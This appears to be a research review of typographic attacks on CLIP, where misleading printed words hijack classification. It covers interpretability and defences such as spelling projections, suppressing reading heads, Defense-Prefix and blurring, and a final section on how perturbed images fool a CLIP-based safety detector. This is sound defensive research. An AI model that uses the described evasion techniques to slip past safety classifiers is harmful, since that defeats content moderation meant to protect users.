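| Task | Plain CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in an ordinary photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
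| Name the object with a string printed on the photograph | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Match a picture of a real word to its text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match a picture of a nonsense string to its text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Identify a real word printed on a photograph | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.2% |
| Find the same photograph without the printed word | 90.0% | 1.2% | 97.8% |

The spelling matrix works better for reading text than the full embedding, although it keeps only an eighth of the dimensions. The cosine similarity of full embeddings also depends on the object, the background and the gap between image and text embeddings, which probably interfere with comparing letters.

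The forgetting matrix removes most of the ability to read. With it, reading accuracy is 1.4% on real words, still far above chance, and much lower on nonsense strings. One possible reason is that real words share some directions with the appearance of the things they name, so removing the word completely would also remove part of the visual concept. The matrix also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about six points.

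### Why orthogonality mattered

The last term in both losses pushes $WW^{\top}$ towards the identity matrix. When the two are equal, the rows of $W$ have length one and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying by $W$ then drops some directions and preserves distances and angles within the rest. At the full 512 dimensions, $W$ could only rotate the space, leaving every cosine unchanged.

Without this term, $W$ can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so training can easily increase the losses it is supposed to increase by distorting the space until little matches anything. The results fit that explanation. Without the term, the forgetting matrix's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 50.4% to 12.9%, and its success at finding the same photograph fell from 97.8% to 23.5%. Images synthesised with this matrix collapsed into a single red pattern.

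Without the orthogonality term, the spelling matrix's accuracy at reading real words fell from 91.9% to 82.1% on the type of data it was trained on. The drop was larger on words cropped from real photographs, which it had not seen in training. At 64 dimensions, it identified 64.6% of these words with the term and 44.8% without it, compared with 69.4% for plain CLIP.

The constraint applies only within each matrix. The losses don't require the spelling directions to be at right angles to the visual ones, so the experiment doesn't show that CLIP stores words and objects completely separately.

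### Labels on real objects

On 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels, the forgetting matrix raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, or about 50 more photographs classified correctly. The matrix was trained only on computer-printed strings, so its effect carried over to handwriting.

A fixed matrix can't add information about a particular photograph. Its only input was the 512 numbers of the embedding, without the pixels or a latent from the original image. In those 50 or so cases, the embedding must have contained enough information to identify the object, even though the written word had the higher cosine. This is stronger evidence than the apple drawings, and it removes the main doubt about them by showing that an embedding can keep the object when the top word is wrong. Neither experiment shows that this happens in every picture, and the matrix still gave the wrong answer for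 about 41 of the 180.

Later work supports the same conclusion with other ways of reading the embedding. *From What to How* (2025) compared text anchors with linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings of several CLIP vision transformers. The classifiers were better at separating real members of a class from pictures that merely contained misleading text. More detailed text prompts also helped. Since the image embeddings were the same, the differences must come from how they were read. But Goh and colleagues had already misled some linear classifiers with handwritten labels, and in *From What to How* the classifiers relied more than the text anchors did on features that merely tend to accompany a class.

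*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports results for two further methods on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. Suppressing features for written text in the encoder's last layer raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. The other method, Defense-Prefix, puts a learned token in front of each class name. This changes the text anchors but not the image embeddings, and on its own it raised accuracy to 83%. The two methods together reached 88%.

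These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the 77.2% from 2022, because the set of photographs seems to vary between papers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports 171 images in 19 categories, not 180 in 20. The gains were much smaller on RTA-100, which has 1,000 real and synthetic attack images in 100 categories. Defense-Prefix raised accuracy there from 66% to 73%, and suppressing the features raised it to 72%. The object may be harder to recover from those embeddings, or the methods may be less suited to those images.

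## Tracing written words through the encoder's attention heads

Corrections to the finished embedding can recover the object's identity despite a misleading label, but they don't show how the word got into the embedding. Attention heads move information from the image patches, including those that contain letters, into the class token. If only a few heads carry the written word, researchers should be able to switch them off without changing much else in the readout.

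### The embedding as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt set out the method behind much of this research in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the class token instead of overwriting it. The final state is therefore the starting state plus everything the layers added. The last map into the shared space is linear, so the image embedding is a sum too:

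$$e=e_0+\sum_{l}m_l+\sum_{l,h,j}c_{l,h,j},\qquad c_{l,h,j}=a_{l,h,j}\,P\,W_{l,h}\,x_{l,j}.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding before scaling to length one, and $e_0$ comes from the starting state. The term $m_l$ comes from the MLP in layer $l$, a small network that processes each token separately. The term $c_{l,h,j}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from patch $j$. The patch's current state is $x_{l,j}$, the matrix $W_{l,h}$ determines what the head copies from it, and the attention weight $a_{l,h,j}$ determines how much. The encoder also rescales the class token just before the final linear map $P$, but for a single image we can treat this rescaling as part of $P$.

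An anchor's score splits up in the same way, because $e\cdot t$ is the sum of each term's dot product with $t$. For an image of a clock with a note reading "taxi", one could add up the part of the "taxi" score that comes from the patches under the note, or from a particular head. This covers only direct contributions. If a later layer transforms what a head wrote into the class token, the result counts as part of the later layer's contribution.

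### Labelling a head with texts

TextSpan, an algorithm from the same paper, describes each head with a list of texts:

1. Run many pictures through the encoder. For each picture $k$, add up what the head brings in from all patches to get one vector, $c_k$.
2. Embed a pool of candidate descriptions, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the directions the head uses.
3. Choose the text $t$ along which the head's output varies most between pictures, meaning the one with the largest variance of $c_k\cdot t$.
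4. Subtract that direction from all the $c_k$ and all the other texts.
5. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The subtraction keeps synonyms off the list, much as the penalty does in SpLiCE.

TextSpan is a text readout applied to one part of the encoder over many pictures. It can only use descriptions from its pool, and its choices depend on the pictures. If few of the pictures contain writing, a head that responds to writing has little to respond to, so its labels may describe some minor side effect. A head that carries written words should push the embedding towards "pizza" when a picture contains that word. A list of foods could therefore describe a head that recognises food or one that responds to the written names of foods, and the labels can't show which.

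The labels did identify some heads that read letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* credits earlier work of this kind with that observation but calls it superficial. A label such as "letters" doesn't show which patches the head uses or whether the head causes a wrong answer. TextSpan can also miss a head that affects the output mainly through later layers.

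### Heads that attend to letters

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead used attention patterns to look for reading heads. They studied five OpenCLIP encoders, ranging from the base size (ViT-B) to ViT-bigG, which has over a billion parameters. To find which layers to search, they printed wrong class names at random places on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained separate linear classifiers on the class token at every layer to predict the object and the word.

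Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in all five encoders. Both accuracies usually rose after the attention step and fell after the MLP, so Hufe and colleagues searched only the attention heads.

For the search, they took 10,000 photographs with almost no text and printed words along the bottom, so that they knew which patches contained letters. Each head's score is the share of the class token's attention to the patches that falls on those letters, averaged over the pictures:

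$$T_h=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pictures}}\ \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_{h,j}}{\sum_{j}a_{h,j}} .$$

In ViT-B, most heads attended no more to the bottom of the picture than to the rest of it. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the encoder. The word classifier's accuracy began to rise only after those layers.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also responded to text that was already in the ImageNet pictures. Its total attention to the patches was higher on pictures with printed words, but it was also high on some ordinary pictures, where the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags. On pictures without text, the class token attends more to itself in this head, so the head brings in little from the patches.

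Attention to letters doesn't prove that a head causes misclassification. Hufe and colleagues therefore switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by zeroing each head's contribution to the class token. They left a head off if this raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and otherwise switched it back on. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

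| Encoder | Heads switched off | ImageNet-100 with a misleading word | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

The search used training pictures with the same kind of printed words as the test pictures in the table. RTA-100 has more varied attacks, so it is a better test of whether the effect carries over, and accuracy there rose by 12 to 17 points. The effect also carried over to a version of CLIP trained to classify skin lesions, for which the researchers repeated the search with medical images. On one melanoma dataset, misleading labels lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off reading heads raised it to 81.4%.

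Hufe and colleagues report that the selected heads make up 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads, but their totals imply 12 heads per layer in every encoder, and the four larger models have 16. For those four models, either the percentages are too high or the search left out a quarter of the heads.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. Hufe and colleagues kept the selected heads but fixed the share $\alpha$ of the class token's attention that goes to itself, and scaled its attention to the patches to total $1-\alpha$. The higher they set $\alpha$, the less often the model chose the written word over the pictured object. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the score for "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4% as $\alpha$ increased. Since $\alpha$ changes only how much the heads take from the patches, this is good evidence that they carry information about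 the word into the class token.

### Scoring the message as well as the attention

A head can attend to letters and still pass on something else, such as the colour of the paper. Liu and colleagues therefore combined attention with the content that the head copies. Let $v_j$ be the vector a head would copy from patch $j$, and $r$ some direction in the head's output space. The strength of that direction in the head's output is $F=\sum_j a_j\,v_j\cdot r$. Its sensitivity to $s_j$, the raw attention score before the softmax, is

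$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(v_j\cdot r-F).$$

This value is positive when the patch has more of $r$ than the head's weighted average, so more attention to the patch would strengthen $r$. For each direction, the researchers averaged the positive values separately over patches with text and patches without, then divided the text average by the sum of the two averages. A head that draws equally on both kinds of patch scores about 0.5, and one that draws only on text scores close to 1.

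The directions were random vectors. Liu and colleagues compare this to a lottery, since with enough draws, some vectors should line up with a concept the head represents. One random direction did score 0.898, with its sensitivity concentrated on the letters. But a head's overall score is an average over all the draws, and it can be high even if almost none of them line up with a concept. For a normally distributed $r$, the average positive part of $a_j(v_j-o)\cdot r$, where $o$ is the head's output, is proportional to $a_j\|v_j-o\|$. The head's score therefore roughly measures how much attention text patches get and how far their content differs from the head's output. This would also explain why repeating the procedure with other random vectors gave almost the same results.

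The scoring used 1,280 pictures with words added in the margins and took less than a minute per encoder. In the last fifth of the layers, Liu and colleagues selected heads that scored at least about one standard deviation above their layer's average, and made the class token attend only to itself in those heads. Changing 15 heads in this way raised ViT-H's accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. Changing only four heads, selected with a stricter threshold, raised it to 66.5%, more than half of the gain.

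### A dictionary for each head

*Label-Free Localization*, from the same group, tries to find out what the heads represent before deciding which to suppress. It uses a sparse dictionary, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. For each head's output $o_h$, a separate encoder $E_h$ produces a long list of features. The dictionary keeps the 128 strongest across the layer and sets the others to zero. A shared decoder $D$ then has to predict $y$, what the attention block adds to the class token and patches:

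$$z=\mathrm{Top}_{128}\big([E_1o_1,\dots,E_Ho_H]+b\big),\qquad \min\ \|y-(Dz+d)\|^2 .$$

Training adjusts the encoders, the decoder and the offsets $b$ and $d$. Because the encoders are separate, each feature belongs to exactly one head. A dictionary that takes all the heads together as input predicts $y$ better, but its features mix the heads so much that assigning a feature to one head is close to guessing.

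**The Clarity Score** measures how alike the pictures are that activate a feature most strongly. If $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the embeddings of those pictures, then

$$CS=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(u_i,u_j).$$

A feature has a high Clarity Score if the pictures that activate it are similar, as they are for a feature that responds to a kind of duck. A feature that responds to writing scores low because it activates on pictures as varied as book covers, product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques. In one layer of ViT-B, a writing feature scored 0.23 and an object feature in another head scored 0.70. The method averages the scores of each head's features and selects heads at least one standard deviation below their layer's average. It requires no labels and no pictures with added text.

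**The Text Attribution Score** is the measure Liu and colleagues used, with the dictionary's learned features in place of random directions. The writing feature above scored 0.92 and the object feature 0.07. In all five encoders, heads in the last fifth of the layers with low Clarity Scores tended to have high Text Attribution Scores. This agreement is useful evidence because the Clarity Score uses the similarity of whole pictures, while the Text Attribution Score uses the location of the text.

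The table gives accuracy averaged over the five encoders. The Materzyńska column covers the photographs of everyday objects with handwritten labels, and the edited-text column covers the ImageNet pictures with signs and lettering added by an image editor.

| Heads chosen by | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | Edited text | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads suppressed | 55.1% | 45.6% or 51.3% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
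| Attention and search (Hufe and colleagues) | 68.5% | 70.7% | – | 81.0% |
| Random directions (Liu and colleagues) | 71.7% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Clarity Score | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Text Attribution Score | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

*Label-Free Localization* reports gains of up to 46.9% with a loss of up to 1% on clean images. The 46.9% gain is from one encoder on one benchmark. With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, ViT-H went from 39.4% to 86.2% on the Materzyńska photographs. Across the four benchmarks, the average gains with this score ranged from about 15 to 37 points. The 1% loss is an average. ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points on clean images, while the other four encoders lost at most 0.8.

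The two starting scores for the Materzyńska photographs differ even though the encoders are the same, which shows how fragile this benchmark is. The percentages in *Label-Free Localization* are consistent with a set of 160 pictures, and those of Liu and colleagues with a set of 180. The 20 missing pictures seem to be easy ones, so leaving them out doesn't explain the high score of 82.4%.

An adaptive version reduces the accuracy lost on clean pictures by suppressing a selected head only when its contribution to the class token is well above the usual level for pictures without text. The average loss with the Clarity Score fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the loss for ViT-bigG fell to 0.4. But accuracy on the Materzyńska photographs dropped from 82.4% to 76.8%.

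### When the Clarity Score goes wrong

The Clarity Score compares pictures using CLIP's own embeddings, which also respond to writing. If the same word appears in many pictures, a feature that responds to it will activate on pictures that CLIP considers similar and will look as if it represents an object.

*Label-Free Localization* tests this by adding text to the 2,500 pictures used for scoring. For each version, it ranks the heads by Clarity Score and compares that ranking with the effect of suppressing each head separately. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

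| Text added to the pictures | ViT-B, similarity from CLIP | ViT-B, from DINOv2 | ViT-H, similarity from CLIP | ViT-H, from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Five different words | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| A hundred different words | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

When only five words were used, the score became nearly useless for ViT-B and completely useless for ViT-H. It still worked when the similarity of the same pictures was measured with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Checking one CLIP result against another can therefore be unreliable, since both can reflect the same written word.

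Even the better correlations are modest, particularly for the larger encoder. A ratio of sensitivities, computed without a dictionary, reached 0.65 for ViT-B and 0.40 for ViT-H, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for the Text Attribution Score. Finding the heads from sensitivities therefore doesn't require a dictionary, but the Clarity Score does, because it scores features. With 50,000 ordinary pictures, the Clarity Score reached 0.71 and 0.40, but only 0.49 and 0.12 with a dictionary that mixed the heads.

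### Removing the letters before a head can carry them

A simpler way to keep written words from affecting the encoder is to hide them. In an appendix, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture and blurred every region it found. On pictures with misleading words, blurring gave higher accuracy than suppressing heads in all five encoders, by about 2 to 11 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two methods was no better than blurring alone, apart from a negligible difference for ViT-H.

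Blurring requires running a text detector on every new picture, while the heads only have to be chosen once. Blurring also doesn't show which part of the encoder carries the word. But these results favour blurring for someone who only wants a readout that isn't influenced by writing.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, hid the letters inside the encoder instead. In many vision transformers, a few patches in uniform areas such as the sky develop extremely large internal values. These outlier patches store information about the whole picture and lose their own local content. Jiang and colleagues traced them to a few neurons, which they call register neurons. They could move the outliers to any patch by copying each register neuron's highest activation there and setting its activation to zero everywhere else.

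They used text recognition to find the largest piece of writing in each RTA-100 picture and moved the outliers onto it. For comparison, they painted over the same area with its average colour.

| OpenAI's CLIP | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.5% |
| Text painted over in the pixels | 7.6% |
| Outliers moved onto the text | 7.5% |

The near-identical results suggest that the edit hides the letters about as well as painting over them does, although it changes only about 0.02% of the neurons. The edit acts early in the encoder, before most of the reading happens, which may be why it does about as well as pixel masking while suppressing late heads doesn't. However, the experiment doesn't show where the encoder reads the text, because any method that erases those patches should have the same effect. The scores come from comparing the right label with the written one, so they aren't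 comparable to the RTA-100 accuracies above, where the encoder had many more classes to choose from.

### Reading the same picture twice

Head suppression gives text readouts a useful test. Calculate the readout once with the full encoder and once with the reading heads suppressed, then compare the scores. Here is an invented example for a mug with the word "tiger" printed on it:

| Anchor | Full encoder | Reading heads suppressed | Change |
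|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| mug | 0.24 | 0.26 | +0.02 |
| coffee | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.01 |
| zoo | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

"Tiger" drops from first to third, which suggests that its high score came from the letters. "Zoo" isn't written anywhere, but it drops too, because the written word had also raised the score of this related anchor. A filter that removed only the words written in the picture would miss "zoo".

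*Label-Free Localization* includes a small version of this comparison, with two anchors per picture. One picture shows a boar beside a neon sign reading "cauliflower", and the other shows a melon with a sticker reading "pot". In both cases, the encoder matched the picture to the written word before suppression and to the object afterward.

Suppressing a head can shift an anchor's score even on pictures without text, so a fair comparison subtracts the average change over such pictures. Repeating the test with randomly chosen heads also helps. *Label-Free Localization* used this control when measuring accuracy, with 20 random sets per encoder, each the same size as the selected set and from the same late layers. On average, the random sets changed accuracy on pictures with misleading text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, while the heads chosen by the Clarity Score raised it by 12.8 to 23.3.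 But the best random set for ViT-bigG raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as the selected heads, so a single random set would be a poor control.

There are two ways to calculate the second readout. One is to subtract the heads' direct contributions from the finished embedding. This subtraction is exact, but it leaves in the word's effects through later layers. The other is to run the encoder again with the heads suppressed, which removes those effects too but may disturb later layers in other ways. All the published accuracy gains come from rerunning the encoder.

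A word can be right even if its score falls. For example, the sign over a pharmacy's door correctly names the shop. The comparison shows what the score depended on, but someone still has to look at the picture to judge whether the word fits.

### How separate reading and seeing are

The small loss on ordinary photographs suggests that most of the information about objects travels through other heads. Some information about the written word also gets through when the selected heads are off. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the five encoders still labeled 11.7% to 31.1% of the Materzyńska photographs with the written word. These and the correct answers make up at least 99% of the photographs, so nearly all the remaining errors matched the written word.

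ViT-L is the clearest exception to the method's success. On those photographs, it reached only 60.6% with the heads Hufe and colleagues selected, and no more than 70.0% with either of the newer approaches. Defense-Prefix, which changes only the text anchors, reached 82.8% in one evaluation and 77.2% in another.

The selected heads respond to the look of writing more than to readable words. Scrambled letters and real words gave similar rankings of the heads by Text Attribution Score, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for ViT-B and 0.79 for ViT-H. In ViT-B, even a blank or solid border identified many of the same heads, so some of them may respond to the edge of the picture. In ViT-H, borders without text didn't identify these heads. Individual heads are also inconsistent. One head in ViT-B picked up "cauliflower" on the neon sign but not "pot" on the sticker.

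Accuracy on ImageNet can't show what happens to reading, because few of its classes depend on it. Hufe and colleagues measured the cost directly with IIIT5K, a collection of pictures of single words, for which the encoder has to pick the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, the results were:

| Encoder | All heads | Reading heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% |
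| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% |

ViT-B lost more than half of its reading accuracy and ViT-H lost less than a fifth, although misleading words became less effective by a similar amount in both. Hufe and colleagues recommend against using the altered encoders for tasks that need reading. *Label-Free Localization* leaves measuring this loss to future work, so its small drop in accuracy on clean images doesn't show that the encoder can still read.

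The papers also differ on where the reading heads are. The highest-scoring head that Hufe and colleagues found in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12, while the two 2026 papers search only the last fifth of the layers. Yet both approaches brought ViT-B to about 68% on RTA-100. Information about a word may pass through several heads in turn, so blocking it at different points has a similar effect. If so, the selected heads are places where that information can be blocked, and there may be no single set of heads that does all the reading.

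*Label-Free Localization* argues that ranking heads by attention is noisy and may pick up correlation instead of cause. This is a fair criticism of the score alone, but Hufe and colleagues also tested each head by switching it off. The newer methods score higher on average, but how much higher is uncertain because the older method's results differ between papers. On the Materzyńska photographs, the older method averaged 70.7% in the original paper, 67.6% when Liu and colleagues reran it with much less data, and 63.7% in *Label-Free Localization*.

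### Little effect on chat models

Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing reading heads in the image encoders of chat models. Many of these encoders have no class token, so they set the selected heads' output to zero for every patch. On the RIO-Bench questions with misleading text, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points for the Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 models and by at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5.

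These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to misleading text, although *Label-Free Localization* calls them substantial. In its evaluation, Gemma3-12B answered 94.6% of the questions correctly without misleading text and 49.9% with the easiest kind. Suppressing the heads raised the second figure to 52.3%. In a further test on the same model, switching off an equal number of random heads worked just as well on the easy and medium questions, but less well on the hard ones. The paper therefore doesn't claim that its choice of heads is better than a random one for these models.

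A chat model receives the outputs for all the patches, so its language model may read the word from them even if the selected heads contribute nothing.

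## Images optimised to match a word, and what they read back as

A readout turns a picture into words, but it is also possible to start with a word and optimise a picture until its embedding is as close as possible to the word's. Hobbyists began making art this way soon after OpenAI released CLIP, and researchers use optimised images to study what an encoder associates with a word. The images often contain the word itself, written out. Some researchers have also turned optimised images back into words, which is riskier than reading a photograph because the encoder was already used to make the image.

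### The search for a picture

The search usually starts from noise. At each step it changes the picture slightly in whatever direction raises its cosine with the text. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, used an objective that amounts to

$$\max_x\ \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\cos\big(V(A_k(x)),\,T(p)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\|x\|_1 .$$

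Here $x$ is the picture, $p$ is the prompt, and $V$ and $T$ are the image and text encoders. Each $A_k$ randomly alters the picture, so every step improves $b$ altered copies at once. The last two terms are the regulariser. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle, and $\|x\|_1$ penalises large pixel values.

Without the alterations and penalties, the search tends to produce a pattern that looks like noise to people but has a very high cosine similarity with the text. Such a pattern depends on exact pixel positions, so shifting the picture lowers the similarity. Kazemi and colleagues rotated the copies by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to a tenth of their width, rescaled them and changed their colours. They ran the search for 3,400 steps, enlarging the picture from 64 pixels wide to 128 and then 224.

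VQGAN+CLIP restricts the search to images that VQGAN, an image generator, can produce. VQGAN builds a picture from a grid of codes, and the search adjusts those codes instead of the pixels.

Neither approach rules out letters, because a word is still legible after a small shift or tilt, and recolouring doesn't change what it spells. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that a printed word can match its text about as closely as a photograph matches its caption. They found an average cosine of 0.317 between words and pictures of them, which is close to the 0.322 between LAION-2B pictures without text and their captions. The comparison is rough because captions are longer than single words.

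Here is an invented example with one real word and one nonsense string:

| Picture | Cosine with "peas" | Cosine with "vhhh" |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl of peas | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The prompt in letters on a blank background | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| A bowl of peas with the prompt written on it | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The objective has no term that distinguishes an object from its written name, so an image optimised for "peas" scores highest when it shows both the vegetable and the word. There is no object to show for "vhhh", so only letters can raise the score much.

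### Counting the letters

Materzyńska and colleagues tested how often lettering appears in generated images by running VQGAN+CLIP on 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings, none of which they had used to train their spelling projections. The images for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" showed letters from the prompt as well as its visual content. Nonsense strings were more likely than real words to produce lettering, and the researchers tentatively suggest this is because they have no visual meaning.

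They then repeated the search with the "learn to spell" and "forget to spell" projections, applying the same matrix to the image and text embeddings before computing their cosine similarity. They ran text-recognition software on the resulting images and counted a detected word if it filled more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

The "learn to spell" pictures had 54.92% more text detections than the "forget to spell" pictures and 25.43% more than those made with plain CLIP. These seem to be differences in percentage points. If so, plain CLIP was about 29.5 points above the "forget to spell" projection, and at least about 590 of its 2,000 pictures had detected lettering. The gap between the two projections was wider for real words than for nonsense.

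The counting rule is crude, which makes the absolute rates uncertain. If the shared letters can appear in any position, a detected "stone" would count as a match for the prompt "lemon", and longer prompts would match by chance more often. The rule also misses lettering that fills less than a tenth of the picture. These errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points, because all the pictures came from the same generator, prompts and software, and only the projection differed. This is good evidence that the letters come from the part of the embedding that holds spelling, rather than from a general tendency of VQGAN to draw text.

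Images made with the forgetting projection still contained text-like textures, which looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet, and a few showed letters from the prompt. The words in images made with the learning projection were legible but often misspelled.

### Changing the word instead of the picture

The learned token that Defense-Prefix puts in front of a class name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog", also changes what an optimised image looks like. To train it, Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, paired ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with copies that had a wrong class name printed on them. The loss is

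$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}} .$$

The defence term is the usual classification loss on the misleading copies, with the prefix in every anchor. The identity term penalises any difference between the softmax percentages for the clean photograph with and without the prefix, which keeps the prefix from changing what the class names mean. When Azuma and Matsui left out this term, average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets dropped from 60.9% to 55.4%; plain CLIP averaged 61.6%.

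The prefix raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5% on three sets of real photographs with misleading labels, and from 34.6% to 44.2% on pictures with printed words. It also helped an object detector built on CLIP, although Azuma and Matsui hadn't trained it for that model. On their version of the COCO dataset with words printed on the objects, the detector's score rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when given the correct boxes.

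Azuma and Matsui used VQGAN+CLIP to test how the prefix changes the images generated for a word. With ordinary prompts, the images for "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained the prompt as written text. Adding the prefix still produced the right kind of object, but the writing turned into nonsense strings. They conclude that the prefix destroys information about the text while losing little of the meaning. This fits their accuracy figures, but they show only a handful of images and don't measure how the lettering changes.

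The forgetting projection left something similar to these nonsense strings. Both methods remove the spelling of a particular word but leave marks that look like writing, possibly because writing is part of how some things normally look in photographs. A packet of frozen peas has print on it, so a picture of peas with illegible print may still match the visual concept. The generator may also add text-like marks of its own.

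Optimised images of single neurons can also mix writing and objects. Goh and colleagues extended an earlier technique for producing varied images of one neuron into faceted feature visualisation, which makes separate images for different kinds of content, such as text. For a neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider", this could avoid a single image in which legs and letters run together. However, steering the optimisation towards text will produce letters, so a text image can show which writing activates the neuron but not how much of its activity on ordinary photographs comes from writing.

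### A landscape that reads back as insults

Kazemi and colleagues found that harmless prompts could produce sexual images. For "A beautiful landscape", three searches from different starting noise all produced images that the safety checker for the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged as unsafe. To investigate why, they ranked 11,913 words by nearness to the prompt, and then to the optimised image.

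The 20 words nearest the prompt included "scenic", "mountains" and "peaceful", and none was offensive. The 20 nearest the image were mostly insults, including ethnic slurs and crude sexual terms. Kazemi and colleagues argue that CLIP's strong tendency to produce unsafe images suggests its training data was poorly curated and probably contained a considerable amount of unsafe content. They may well be right, but the list of insults is weak evidence for this.

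The vocabulary combined 10,000 common English words with two lists of profanity and a list of names for body parts. These three lists supplied about 1,900 words, or 16% of the vocabulary. Including them made the result possible but can't explain why they took nearly every place, since twenty words drawn at random would include only about three of them.

Nine of the 20 entries contain "head", and one of these is listed twice. None of the nine describes a landscape, and most don't describe nudity either. This suggests that the image lay closer to something these compound words share in the text encoder, perhaps their form, than to a common meaning shown in the picture.

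The two lists are also hard to compare. The first comes from matching text against text, and the second from matching an image against text across the modality gap, where hubs can distort the ranking. The insults can't be hubs for every image, because when Kazemi and colleagues read out an ordinary photograph of an actress, the first words were mostly facial features, first names and compliments. Some offensive words did appear further down among the nearest 200. The insults could still be hubs for optimised images, which look unlike anything in the training data. Reading back images made from many other harmless prompts, and from no prompt at all, would test this.

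It may seem odd that an image optimised for a landscape isn't nearest to the word "landscape". But the search controls only the cosine with the whole prompt. Let $u$ be the image embedding and $p$ the prompt embedding, both of length one, with $c=u\cdot p$. Everything else in the image embedding points along some direction $r$ at right angles to $p$, so an anchor $t$ scores

$$u\cdot t=c\,(p\cdot t)+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,(r\cdot t).$$

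Suppose the search reaches $c=0.45$. With invented numbers, "landscape" might have a cosine of 0.85 with the prompt and −0.05 with $r$, while an insult has 0.65 and 0.08. The insult then scores 0.364 and "landscape" 0.338. At $c=0.9$, "landscape" would score higher, by 0.74 to 0.62. An image can therefore match its prompt better than any photograph does and still have a readout that depends mostly on $r$, which the prompt doesn't determine.

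### Who checks the safety checker?

The researchers also saw sexual content in the pictures, so the word list isn't their only evidence. But for the larger counts, they relied on the safety checker. They don't explain how it works, but it probably uses CLIP embeddings too. A similar detector, used to clean LAION's data, is a small classifier on top of a CLIP encoder.

Optimised images can easily mislead such a detector. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed harmless images so that their CLIP embeddings moved towards those of 16 unsafe ones. No pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255. The LAION detector correctly passed 98.2% of the harmless images before the change and only 13.1% afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues, unlike Croce and colleagues, weren't trying to fool the detector, but a flag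 on an optimised image is still much weaker evidence of nudity than a flag on a photograph.

Comparing encoders gives better support for the conclusion about training data. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine celebrity names with three encoders of the same design. The shares below come from adding up their counts for the five women and the four men.

| Training data | Flagged images, women's names | Flagged images, men's names |
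|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 66.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-400M | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| LAION-2B | 17.2% | 10.5% |

The prompts and the checker were the same for all three encoders, so the differences must come from how the encoders were trained, most likely from their data. A checker that flagged all optimised images alike would not produce these differences. The results suggest that OpenAI's encoder learned a stronger link between women's names and sexual content than the other two did.

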